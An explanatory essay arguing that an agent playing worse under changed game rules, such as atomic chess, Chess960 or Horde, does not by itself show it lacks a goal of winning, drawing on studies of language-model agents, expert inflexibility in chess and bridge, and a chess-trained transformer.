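# Why playing worse under changed rules does not by itself show that an agent has no goal

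## Background: rule variants, strength of play and goals

Atomic chess is a form of chess in which every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and everything else within one square of the capture, except pawns. Under the rules in *Atomic*, a page on the open-source chess website Lichess, a king can never capture, because the explosion would remove it too, and a player who blows up the opposing king wins immediately.

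Suppose someone explains the explosion rule to a computer system that plays ordinary chess well, then starts a game of atomic chess with it. White moves a knight to f3, and the system, playing Black, moves its queen's pawn to d5, a common reply in ordinary chess. In atomic chess this reply loses by force. White's knight moves to e5 and threatens to capture the pawn on f7, which would blow up the black king next to it. If Black moves that pawn, the knight goes to d7, where Black cannot capture it without blowing up its own king. The knight then captures the bishop on f8, and the explosion destroys the king. The system makes similar blunders in later games.

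This collapse has two possible explanations. The system may be trying to win but unable to work out the new game, so it fails to foresee the explosions or foresees them too late. Or it may never have been trying to win, even at ordinary chess, and only produced the sort of moves that strong players produce, which happened to win under the old rules. These explanations lead to different expectations about what the system will do later, for instance once it has had time to learn how explosions work. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise the same difficulty for agents built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a text. They point out that an agent that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the capability.

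### Goal pursuit, capability and recall

*Goal pursuit* means choosing actions because the agent expects them to bring about a certain outcome, such as a win. The definition does not require a conscious mind, so it can apply to a chess engine such as Stockfish, which *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes as the strongest. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, gives the resulting positions a numerical value and plays the move that leads to the best value it can force. That value serves as its expectation of the outcome.

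*Capability* is what an agent can do when it makes full use of its knowledge, calculation and time. An agent may play below its capability for many reasons, such as haste or boredom.

*Recall* is choosing a move because it fits remembered patterns, without working out its consequences under the current rules. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habit and goal-directed action, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) apply to AI in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Habitual behaviour is automatic and responds only weakly to the value of the goal, while goal-directed behaviour involves choosing actions by their outcomes.

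An agent can have a goal, capability or recall without the other two. A beginner who learned the rules an hour ago may choose every move in the hope of checkmate and still lose every game. She has the goal, but very little capability and nothing to recall. A grandmaster who wants to go home may move whichever piece is nearest in an unfamiliar position. He is still capable of playing well, but he is neither remembering anything nor trying to win. An opening book has only recall. It is a file of known positions with a good reply to each, which a chess program can consult at the start of a game. It supplies excellent moves but calculates nothing, and it is useless once the game leaves the stored positions.

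Systems that learn from examples are harder to classify. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a small language model called KinGPT only on pairs of a chess position and its best move, and argues that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT never played a game in training, so it never won or lost one. The training data alone cannot show whether it chooses moves by recall. Recall is a natural guess, but a network might also learn to look a move or two ahead because this helps it name the best move.

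Recall, capability and goal pursuit often occur together. A grandmaster may play the first fifteen moves from memory because she expects the memorised line to serve her well, so she is using recall to pursue a goal. Capability and goal pursuit are also easy to confuse, since strong play usually involves both. Everitt and colleagues distinguish them by defining goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". One of their examples is an agent that must measure the heights of blocks and build the tallest tower it can from them. If it measures badly, it will not build the best tower, but it can still be highly goal-directed if it does its best with the measurements it can make.

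### Four kinds of rule variant

A *rule variant* is a familiar game with a change to the starting position, what a move does, what counts as winning, or only the labels.

In Chess960, a computer or a throw of dice shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game. FIDE's *Guidelines II. Chess960 Rules*, the official rules of the International Chess Federation, require the king to stand between the two rooks, the bishops to stand on squares of opposite colours, and Black's pieces to stand opposite White's. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, 6 squares left for the queen, 10 ways to put two knights on the remaining 5 squares, and one way to place the king and rooks on the last three, which gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, including the ordinary one. Pieces then move as they always do, and each player still aims at checkmate. Only castling, the joint move of king and rook,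 needs an adjustment, because either piece may begin on an unusual square. Under the rules in Lichess' *Chess960*, both pieces finish where ordinary castling would have put them. A player who switches from chess to Chess960 therefore loses the use of memorised openings but can still use nearly everything else they have learned.

Atomic chess changes what a move does. The pieces start in their usual places and move in the usual way, but a capture causes an explosion that affects up to eight squares around it, so some of the most basic chess knowledge no longer holds. Giving up a queen for a well-defended pawn is a blunder in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess a queen that takes a pawn next to the enemy king wins the game, however many pieces defend the pawn, as long as the capturing player's own king is out of range. It is a slightly impure example, because exploding the king also adds a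 new way to win alongside checkmate.

Horde chess changes the winning condition for only one side. Chess.com's guide *Horde Chess* gives the rules. Black has the normal army, while White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins as usual, by checkmating the black king. Black cannot win by checkmate because White has no king, and must instead capture every white pawn, along with any piece that a pawn has become by promotion. Most other rules stay the same, except that pawns from White's first rank may advance two squares on their first move and again on their second.

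Other games change the aim, some slightly and some drastically. Among the games in Lichess' *Variants*, King of the Hill lets a player win by bringing the king to the centre of the board, and Three-Check by giving check three times. Under the rules in Lichess' *Antichess*, the aim is reversed, and a player wins by losing every piece or by having no legal move left. Antichess also changes other rules, since captures are compulsory and the king has no special status. One version of noughts and crosses reverses only the aim, so that whoever completes three in a row loses, while the grid and the permitted moves stay the same.

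A change of labels leaves the game itself alone. Someone might rename the knight, or write the columns of the board with different letters. The correspondence between the old game and the new one can be much harder to see than that. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, each number once only, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Now write the numbers in a square:

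| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does, so the number game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Someone who never loses at noughts and crosses already has all the strategy that the number game requires, but may still lose at it because they don't spot the square or lose track of it halfway.

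Arghal and colleagues use changes that come close to relabelling. A language model must cross a grid, written out as text, to reach a goal square. They reflect the grid, rotate it by 90 degrees, flip it along its diagonal, or swap the start with the goal. Each change alters the correct sequence of steps but preserves the size of the grid, the density of obstacles and the length of the shortest path.

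### Measuring strength of play

A *capability drop* is a fall in measured strength of play from the standard game to the variant. The name is convenient, but observers see only a fall in performance, and its apparent size depends on the measure.

The *legal-move rate* is the share of an agent's moves that obey the rules. It is a poor measure of strength, because a program that picks at random among the legal moves scores 100%.

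An *Elo rating* expresses strength through results against other players, in such a way that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 points to about 76%. Lichess warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* against treating ratings as absolute numbers, since they compare players only within a pool. A rating of 1500 in ordinary chess and the same rating in Horde do not necessarily represent equal skill, because different people play the two games.

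*Centipawn loss* is the amount by which a move worsens the mover's position in the evaluation of a chess engine, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compute it as

min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1000),

with both evaluations from the mover's point of view. The best move in a position costs nothing and a blunder costs well over 100. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as walking into checkmate.

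*Loss of winning probability per move* turns the engine's evaluations into chances of winning before it compares them. Lichess uses a curve fitted to real games, which simplifies to

winning chance in % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

The conversion accounts for the fact that the same centipawn loss can change a player's winning chances by very different amounts. Losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 25%, but losing 300 from a 1,000-centipawn lead lowers it only from about 98% to 93%.

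Both of these last measures need an engine programmed with the game's rules. Mészáros and colleagues note that ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's objective is not checkmate. For the same reason, its evaluations would be a poor guide to Black's moves. The researchers instead used Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for variants.

### Why researchers change the rules

Strong play in a familiar game can come from recall, and chess players worried about this long before computer scientists did. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) reports that at the highest level the first 15 to 20 moves often follow lines stored in databases of millions of games. The Dutch enthusiast Philip Julius van Zuylen van Nijevelt proposed random starting positions as early as 1792. The former world champion Bobby Fischer presented the variant now known as Chess960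 in 1996 to reward understanding over memory.

Language models make the problem worse, because their developers train them on enormous text collections that outsiders cannot inspect. Pleiss and colleagues assume that common opening positions appear many times in the books, forum discussions and game records in this text, so a model could play them well by retrieval alone. They define memorisation as accurate performance on such material, and generalisation as accurate performance on material unlike the training data. Chess suits this distinction because it has roughly 10^43 legal positions, and a game can reach a position nobody has seen before within a few moves.

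Changing the rules goes further than using a new position because it can turn a helpful remembered move into a mistake, as happens with the pawn move to d5 in atomic chess. Experimenters have applied the same idea outside chess, in "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks where a usual assumption no longer holds. They use all these designs to find out how much of an agent's skill remains when memory stops helping. But losing familiar patterns hurts every player who relied on them, including a grandmaster who is trying as hard as she can to win.

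## The inference from weak play to no goal, premise by premise

Someone who watches a strong chess system collapse at atomic chess, and concludes that it was never trying to win, relies on an argument like this:

1. An agent that wants to win adapts when the rules change.
2. This agent did not adapt.
3. Therefore, this agent does not want to win.

"Wants to win" here means only that the agent pursues winning as a goal, as defined above. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. But the first premise is false as a general statement, and establishing the second takes more than a string of lost games.

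The first premise is tempting because people often recognise a goal by how behaviour adjusts to obstacles. A woman walking to the station who finds the street closed will take another. If she kept walking into the barrier, an onlooker would start to doubt that she was going to the station.

Adjusting successfully also takes skill, however, and an agent can lack the skill but still have the goal. In *Focus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adamShimi (2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo would lose consistently to the stronger program AlphaZero but would still aim to win. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agrees that having a goal does not require full competence, although Shah considers generalisation to new situations a key feature of having one. Shah also describes someone who wants to eat sweet things but chooses a bitter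 fruit because they don't know how it tastes.

Very weak play makes a goal harder to detect. adamShimi concedes in *Focus* that below some level of play it becomes debatable whether the player is trying to win. A commenter adds that if something cannot learn the rules, knowing that it wants to win predicts little except that it will keep playing. Both remarks are about what an observer can infer from the moves, and a player may have a goal that nobody can infer.

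### Six steps from wanting to win to a good move

An agent that wants to win will play a variant well only if it also notices the rule change, tracks the position, generates candidate moves, judges their consequences, chooses a move on that basis, and answers with a legal move. Failure at any one of these steps can ruin its play.

An agent that fails to notice the change keeps playing the old game, perhaps very well. In atomic chess it develops its pieces, defends its pawns and loses pieces to explosions it didn't anticipate. This is *script-following*, which means continuing to play what was right under the old rules after they have changed. Telling an agent about the new rule may not prevent it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) examines how reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, handle mathematics problems and puzzles with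 unusual conditions. The models could follow the unusual instructions but tended to override them and return to a familiar line of reasoning.

Weak play sometimes results from inadequate instructions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a comparison in which people beat language models at handling sentences nested inside other sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

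An agent that has understood the rule may still lose track of the position. A single capture in atomic chess can empty nine squares, and a player who forgets one of them will defend a piece that no longer exists or announce a mate that isn't there. These moves look absurd to an onlooker, but they would be reasonable in the position the player has in mind.

Keeping track can be much harder for a language model than for a person. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute that illustrates this. Language models had matched or beaten average human performance on letter puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting places along an unfamiliar alphabet, which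 language models do badly unless they can run a program. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models did worse because they counted poorly, and the drop is little evidence about whether they can reason by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf call the underlying mistake *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that failure on a test always shows the absence of the ability the test was meant to measure. The first premise applies the same assumption to a goal. Millière and Rathkopf also mention a case where researchers could make the reverse mistake and take a missing motive for a missing ability. To test whether animals recognise themselves, researchers put a mark on the animals' bodies and show them a mirror, but an animal may ignore the mark because it doesn't want to remove it.

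The third step, generating candidate moves, can fail because of experience. A player with years of ordinary chess may never consider giving up her queen for a pawn, even where the capture would immediately win an atomic game. She chooses sensibly among the moves she looks at but misses one whole kind of move. If someone pointed to the capture, she might see at once that it wins.

An agent that misjudges consequences makes moves that look plausible and fail a little later. Such an agent should do worse as problems require more calculation, and Arghal and colleagues found this pattern in their grid experiments. The share of the model's steps that were optimal fell as the grids grew larger and the obstacles denser. The model's task was to reach the goal square on every grid, and nothing suggests that its goal was weaker on the larger ones. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that the same model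 can fail a problem but solve it when allowed to write a longer chain of reasoning first.

A failure at the fifth step looks most like indifference, because the agent appears to know better. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on a grid where it had to fetch a key and pass a locked door. In three illustrative cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They obtained these reports by asking separately, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose its move. But they also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, and recorded 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of the model's reports about the current situation stayed correct throughout.

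*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap". A language model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs, first calculating a score for each option from that option's past results. In 89% of cases, it identified the right option in its written calculation. The researchers scored its actual choice separately, since a correct calculation did not guarantee a correct choice.

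An agent that fails at this step may still have a goal. It is not pursuing one in the sense used here if its judgement never governs its choices, however well it calculates. But if its judgement usually governs its choices and an old habit sometimes overrides it, the agent is more like a player who sees the right move and plays the wrong one. Millière and Rathkopf describe something comparable in small neural networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, where memorised answers kept interfering with a general method the networks had already developed. We can seldom tell from a few bad moves which kind of agent made them.

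Finally, the agent has to give its move in a form that the game accepts. *Game Arena* (2026), a competition between language models, does not list the legal moves in chess, and a model that is still proposing illegal moves after a set number of retries loses the game. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. Of the mistakes counted, 62.1% were responses in which the software could find no usable action, and the rest were illegal moves.

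*ChessArena* (2025) shows how much this can distort a judgment of a player. When OpenAI's o3 played without a list of legal moves, the software could not read 51.1% of its answers, and another 1.6% were illegal moves. Yet its top-move rate, which measures how often a player finds a leading move, was 78.6%, against 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the list. Since fewer than half of o3's answers were legal moves, the 78.6% must refer only to those. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking played both with and without the list. Its share of legal moves rose from 74.4% without the list to 97.6% with it, while its top-move rate was 51.4% in both cases.

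Models are also known to have trouble with answer formats outside chess. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a question about other people's beliefs in the required form but still assigns higher probability to the correct continuation.

The first premise therefore needs a condition: an agent that wants to win adapts if all six steps work. The argument then supports only the conclusion that either the agent does not want to win or at least one step failed. Everitt and colleagues make the same allowance for their tower-building agent when it measures badly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it, and concludes, much more strongly, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The corrected argument does not depend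 on that conclusion and only requires an observer to check the steps before deciding that the agent does not want to win.

### How people and language agents failed to master new games

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, followed people and language agents through repeated play of three games. In Four in a Row, players drop pieces into a seven-column grid. Othello6 is Othello on a smaller, six-by-six board, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own. In CircleCat, the player places one wall per turn to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Each game has a tempting habit that leads to poor play, such as capturing as many discs as possible or always putting the wall next to the cat. The researchers measured whether players shifted from these habits to moves that a computer evaluation rated highly.

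Nearly all the people improved. The researchers removed incomplete sessions, and none of the remaining participants had played their game recently. All 12 people in Four in a Row came closer to the best moves, 10 of the 11 in Othello6 made better decisions in critical positions, and all 9 in CircleCat became better at closing escape routes.

Their median win rate stayed at 0% in Othello6 and 20% in CircleCat, and rose only from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row. An observer who counted only wins in Othello6 would have concluded that these people did not adapt, and would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The second premise can fail this way whenever the measure of adaptation is too crude.

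The researchers also tested four agent designs that keep written lessons from earlier games, and had each play all three games dozens of times. The agents sometimes improved, but their gains were unstable and often disappeared. Guo and colleagues sort the failures into four levels, which largely match the later steps between wanting to win and winning.

The lowest level is simulating states. In its 50th game of Four in a Row, an agent called CEL dropped a piece and described the move as an immediate win, with four pieces in a vertical line. The line was not complete, the game continued, and CEL lost. By then CEL had accumulated a very long strategy text, but this could not help much while it was wrong about where its pieces were.

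At the next level, evaluating futures, an agent called ReasoningBank reached an Othello6 position with only two legal moves. It sensibly wrote that it should decide by analysing concrete sequences, but later it twice had to pass because it had no legal move, and it lost 12 discs to 24. Guo and colleagues blame a failure to compare the two moves properly. They may be right, but their account of the game does not establish that the other move would have prevented the loss.

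The third level is turning strategy into action. Before its 50th game of CircleCat, CEL already had advice in its notes to seal gaps shared by several escape routes. In that game, it still waited until the cat was one step from the top edge and then blocked only one exit, so the cat escaped through the cell next to that exit.

Learning from experience is the highest level. CEL added to its notes after that defeat, but in the next game the cat escaped through the same cell. This ability goes beyond the six steps needed for a single move, but observers who rely on the first premise often assume it too, because they expect an agent that wants to win to stop repeating its mistakes.

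The levels build on one another, so a fault in simulating the board can spoil the evaluation, the strategy and the lessons the agent draws afterwards. An agent that misreads the board may make the same blunder in game after game, and an onlooker may mistake this for indifference. Guo and colleagues based this classification on a close reading of selected games. They do not say how common each failure was, and they did not test whether the agents wanted to win. Their cases show that lasting failure can have causes other than a missing goal, but do not show whether these agents had one.

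### When the software makes the moves

The second premise also assumes that the recorded moves were the agent's own. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games between seven language models, correcting their own earlier paper on those games, and found that many of the recorded moves were not the models' own. The software had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Models that reason at length before answering often used the whole limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software then filled in a fixed action and continued the game without reporting an error.

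The worst affected model was Moonshot's Kimi K2. In a bluffing game called Strategic Claim, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, announces a number at least as high, and sets a threshold for challenging the opponent. Kimi K2 gave no answer on 1,274 of its 1,280 turns, and each time the software announced 1 on its behalf. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players decide in every round whether to cooperate or betray each other, the software recorded an empty answer as betrayal. It did so for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 decisions. The earlier paper had credited the model with "strategic defection timing", a claim the authors have now withdrawn.

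In another of the games, a sealed auction, the same fault made Kimi K2 appear to bid almost perfectly. When a model gave no usable bid, the software bid half of the item's value, which happens to be the bid game theory recommends for that auction. Kimi K2 failed to give a usable bid 88.8% of the time. The fault also raised other models' ratings in Strategic Claim by 43 to 176 points, because they were beating an opponent that was not really playing.

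A separate error made bluffing appear to collapse when it had not. Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the instructions for Strategic Claim without changing the payoffs, which is close to a change of labels. Their earlier paper reported that bluffing then fell to zero in both models they tested. The analysis program had looked for the moves in a part of the log that was empty for the reworded games, and it recorded zero instead of marking the data as missing. In the transcripts, Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under every wording when it held a low number, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to between 65% and 67%. These rates are rough because there were only ten games for each model and wording. The wordings also differed in more than style, since only the original used the word "bluff".

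Pechon-Elkins and Chun now count a move only if the recorded action matches the one they can recover from the model's raw answer. Anyone relying on the second premise needs a similar check, because otherwise an agent may appear not to adapt only because of a time limit or a line of code.

### How much a fall in play should change the estimate

Suppose the record is sound and the agent really did play much worse. The corrected argument leaves two explanations, a missing goal and a broken step, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. It combines how likely the goal seemed beforehand with how strongly each explanation predicts a capability drop:

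P(goal | drop) = P(drop | goal) × P(goal) / [P(drop | goal) × P(goal) + P(drop | no goal) × P(no goal)]

P(drop | goal) is the probability that the agent's play gets worse given that it has the goal of winning, and P(goal | drop) is the probability that it has that goal given that its play got worse.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An observer starts with even odds, so P(goal) is 0.50. The variant is unfamiliar, and the observer expects a drop with probability 0.80 if the agent has the goal and 0.95 if it does not. The second figure is below 1 because an agent without the goal may still do well where its old habits happen to suit the new rules. After the drop, the probability of the goal is

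(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the rival. Here it is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2 in favour of no goal, which is weak evidence. A drop would be no evidence at all if it were equally probable with and without the goal. The claim that a fall in play does not *by itself* show that an agent has no goal means that this ratio is usually close to 1 when nobody has checked the agent's skills.

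Moderate unreliability at each step is enough to produce a figure as high as 0.80. If each of the six steps works 76% of the time and the steps fail independently, all six work only 0.76⁶ ≈ 19% of the time. An agent that wants to win will then play badly in about four games out of five.

Now suppose that separate tests show the needed skills to be intact in this variant, so that the observer expects a drop with probability only 0.10 if the agent has the goal. (With six independent steps, each would have to work more than 98% of the time.) Suppose also that an agent without the goal would have been just as likely to pass those tests, and leave the other figures as they were. The same fall in play now gives

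(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.05 / 0.525 ≈ 0.10.

The likelihood ratio has risen to 9.5, so the drop is now strong evidence against the goal. The observer's conclusion should still depend on how probable the goal seemed beforehand. Someone who began at 0.90, perhaps because the program's code contains an explicit search for winning moves, would end at about 0.88 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

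Repeated defeats add very little to the evidence from the first, because the games are not independent. An agent that cannot work out what an explosion removes will lose the tenth game for the same reason as the first, whether or not it wants to win. If ten bad games were independent observations, each with a ratio of about 1.2, together they would lower the probability of the goal from 0.50 to about 0.15.

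## People and engines that aim to win and still play variants badly

The calculation above used an invented number, an 80% chance that an agent with the goal of winning would play worse in an unfamiliar variant. Psychologists have found that people who plainly want to do well often do much worse when the task changes, and that other experts do not expect this drop.

### Expert bridge players under new rules

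Bridge is a card game in which two pairs of players compete to win tricks, each made up of one card from every player. In a study published in 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play it against a computer under changed rules. Some changes were perceptual, as renaming the suits would be, and others altered the deep structure of the game, as changing who plays first in the next trick would.

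*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes, supposedly because their automatic routines interfered with new ones. It also reports that the novices had more trouble with perceptual changes, which could mean more than the experts had, or more than the novices themselves had with deep changes. In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Kilov cites Sternberg and Frensch's 1992 chapter *On Being an Expert* for the broader claim that experts generally suffered more than novices from any rule change. That claim contradicts the first reading but not the second.

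In both accounts, deep changes hurt the experts more than the novices, yet the experts still played the altered game better. The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a player wants to win. The experts had spent years on bridge, and it is much more likely that they had more to lose than that they cared less about winning than beginners did. A novice has few routines for a new rule to disrupt, and a player already near the bottom of the scale cannot fall far.

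Bilalić and colleagues object to calling such players inflexible experts. They argue that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. Kilov similarly allows that a large enough rule change can turn an expert into a non-expert who is as able as before. This is a good reason not to read a drop in capability as a change in the player. The player has the same abilities and the same wish to win, but is less capable at the new game than at the old one.

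Kilov describes similar failures in other fields. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced a rule about deductions. Professional baseball hitters, who routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 km/h, could not hit the pitches of the Olympic softball champion Jenny Finch, who throws a larger ball at about 110 km/h. The playing field and pitching style were also different. Experts at blindfold chess, who play without seeing the board, lost track of the pieces when the moves were random.

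Some findings of this kind are uncertain. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, but Bilalić and colleagues point out that a better-controlled replication found the opposite. The softball case is more of an anecdote than an experiment, but nobody would conclude from it that the hitters were not trying to hit the ball.

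### Chess masters who miss a shorter mate

A bridge player who does badly under a new rule may have misunderstood it. Bilalić and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the normal rules of chess and testing whether a familiar solution would stop strong players from finding a better one. Psychologists call this kind of interference the *Einstellung* effect, from the German word for a mental set.

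In 1942, Abraham Luchins used puzzles about measuring water with jugs to show that practising one method can keep people from finding another. After solving five problems by the same long method, 64% of people failed a problem that only a shorter method could solve, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method.

Chess players need no such preparation, because they already know many standard patterns. One is smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then gives checkmate. Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong players a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. They asked for the shortest way to win, set no time limit, and had the players think aloud. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved so that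 the smothered mate no longer worked. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second version.

| Players | Average rating | Found the three-move mate with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
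| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, masters did about as well as Class B players did without it, and candidate masters did no better than Class C players. The familiar solution lowered their performance by the equivalent of about 600 rating points. In an ordinary game, a player rated 600 points higher has an expected score of about 97%.

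All of these players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The international masters who found the shorter mate searched for a median of 9 seconds, as did those who missed it. Masters who found it took 10 seconds, and those who missed it stopped after 8. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the source of the inflexibility "is not motivational".

The times rule out the idea that the successful players simply tried for longer, but not the possibility that more time would have helped. When the smothered mate was blocked, candidate masters took two minutes on average to find the three-move mate. When it was available, they searched for only 8 seconds before settling for the smothered mate. They might have found the better one if they had kept looking, but they already had a forced win and no sign that they had missed anything. Bilalić and colleagues (2010) later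 added that the first idea continues to bias players' attention even when they believe they are looking for alternatives.

A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked players for the best move, with a limit of five minutes. Across four problems, grandmasters and international masters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. In one problem, the familiar move lost the game by force. A quarter of the strongest group still missed the right move, and only one or two of the 12 candidate masters found it.

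Other strong players did not expect this. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 experts both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of international masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters. The real figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One expert said that no master would miss it. Observers who make the same mistake about a rule variant will set P(drop | goal) too low and so treat a bad result as much stronger evidence of a missing goal than it is.

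The last experiment tested 12 specialists in a particular opening. In the first position, Black's best plan began with pushing a pawn to g5. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made the push a mistake. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop stayed on its new square, but a white knight had also moved, which made the push good again. Only four players, all of them grandmasters, chose it. Most of the players mentioned the push but rejected it because they misjudged its consequences. In the smothered-mate problem, by contrast, most of those who missed the better move never thought of it. The players who failed in either way knew the rules perfectly and were looking for the best move.

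### A network trained to copy an engine

Mészáros and colleagues ran a comparable test on a program. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with about 270 million parameters on about 525 million chess positions from Lichess games. Each position came with the move that Stockfish had scored highest after spending a twentieth of a second on each legal move. The network receives a line of text describing the position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and plays the most probable one. It does no explicit search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

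Before training the network, the researchers removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with (such as three white queens) or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They could then test the network on kinds of position it had never seen.

The network followed the rules well in these tests. All its moves were legal in ordinary test positions, and about 97% were legal in the kinds of position the researchers had removed. In puzzles with such positions, 99.6% of its moves were legal, and all the illegal ones involved a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king. In one case, the network chose a queen move that would have been checkmate if the queen had not been pinned.

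The quality of the network's moves fell much more. On ordinary test positions it chose the move Stockfish ranked first 56.3% of the time. On the removed kinds of position, outside the puzzles, this fell to about 30%. The researchers also built boards with up to 15 white knights, on which 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's. Whole games are a better test than these percentages, which exaggerate some of the differences because the network can differ from Stockfish without playing badly when a position has several good moves.

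Mészáros and colleagues therefore let the network play on Lichess and also entered it in three tournaments, one for each game. In standard chess and Chess960, it faced five versions of Stockfish, set to the engine's five lowest skill levels. In Horde, it faced five versions of Fairy-Stockfish. Each pair of players met 100 times, so each player played 500 games per tournament.

| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
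|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of its Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Tournament place out of six | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |

The network lost 63% of its Chess960 games on Lichess, compared with 35% in standard chess. Its Lichess rating was no lower in Chess960, but each variant has its own pool of players, so the two ratings are not directly comparable. The Chess960 figures are also hard to reconcile. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against an opponent rated 2041, yet the network scored 30%. Its opponents probably ranged from far too strong for it to weak enough to beat.

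The tournaments show a clear drop, from 61% to 36% against the same five opponents. Chess960 is not a harder game on average, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain this. Barthelemy estimated how hard it is to find the best moves from each of the 960 starting positions, using the gap between the best and second-best move at every turn. If Δ is that gap in centipawns, the cost of identifying the best move is

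log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)) bits.

Two equally good moves cost one bit, while a gap of 50 centipawns costs only about 0.01. Over the opening moves, the totals for different starting positions ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits, and the ordinary starting position was close to the average. (A high total does not necessarily mean that mistakes are expensive, because choosing the second of two nearly equal moves does little harm.)

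Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger against Stockfish than on Lichess because human players also play worse in Chess960. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, while people rely on patterns and memorised openings. If this explanation is right, testing the network only against people would underestimate how much worse it had become.

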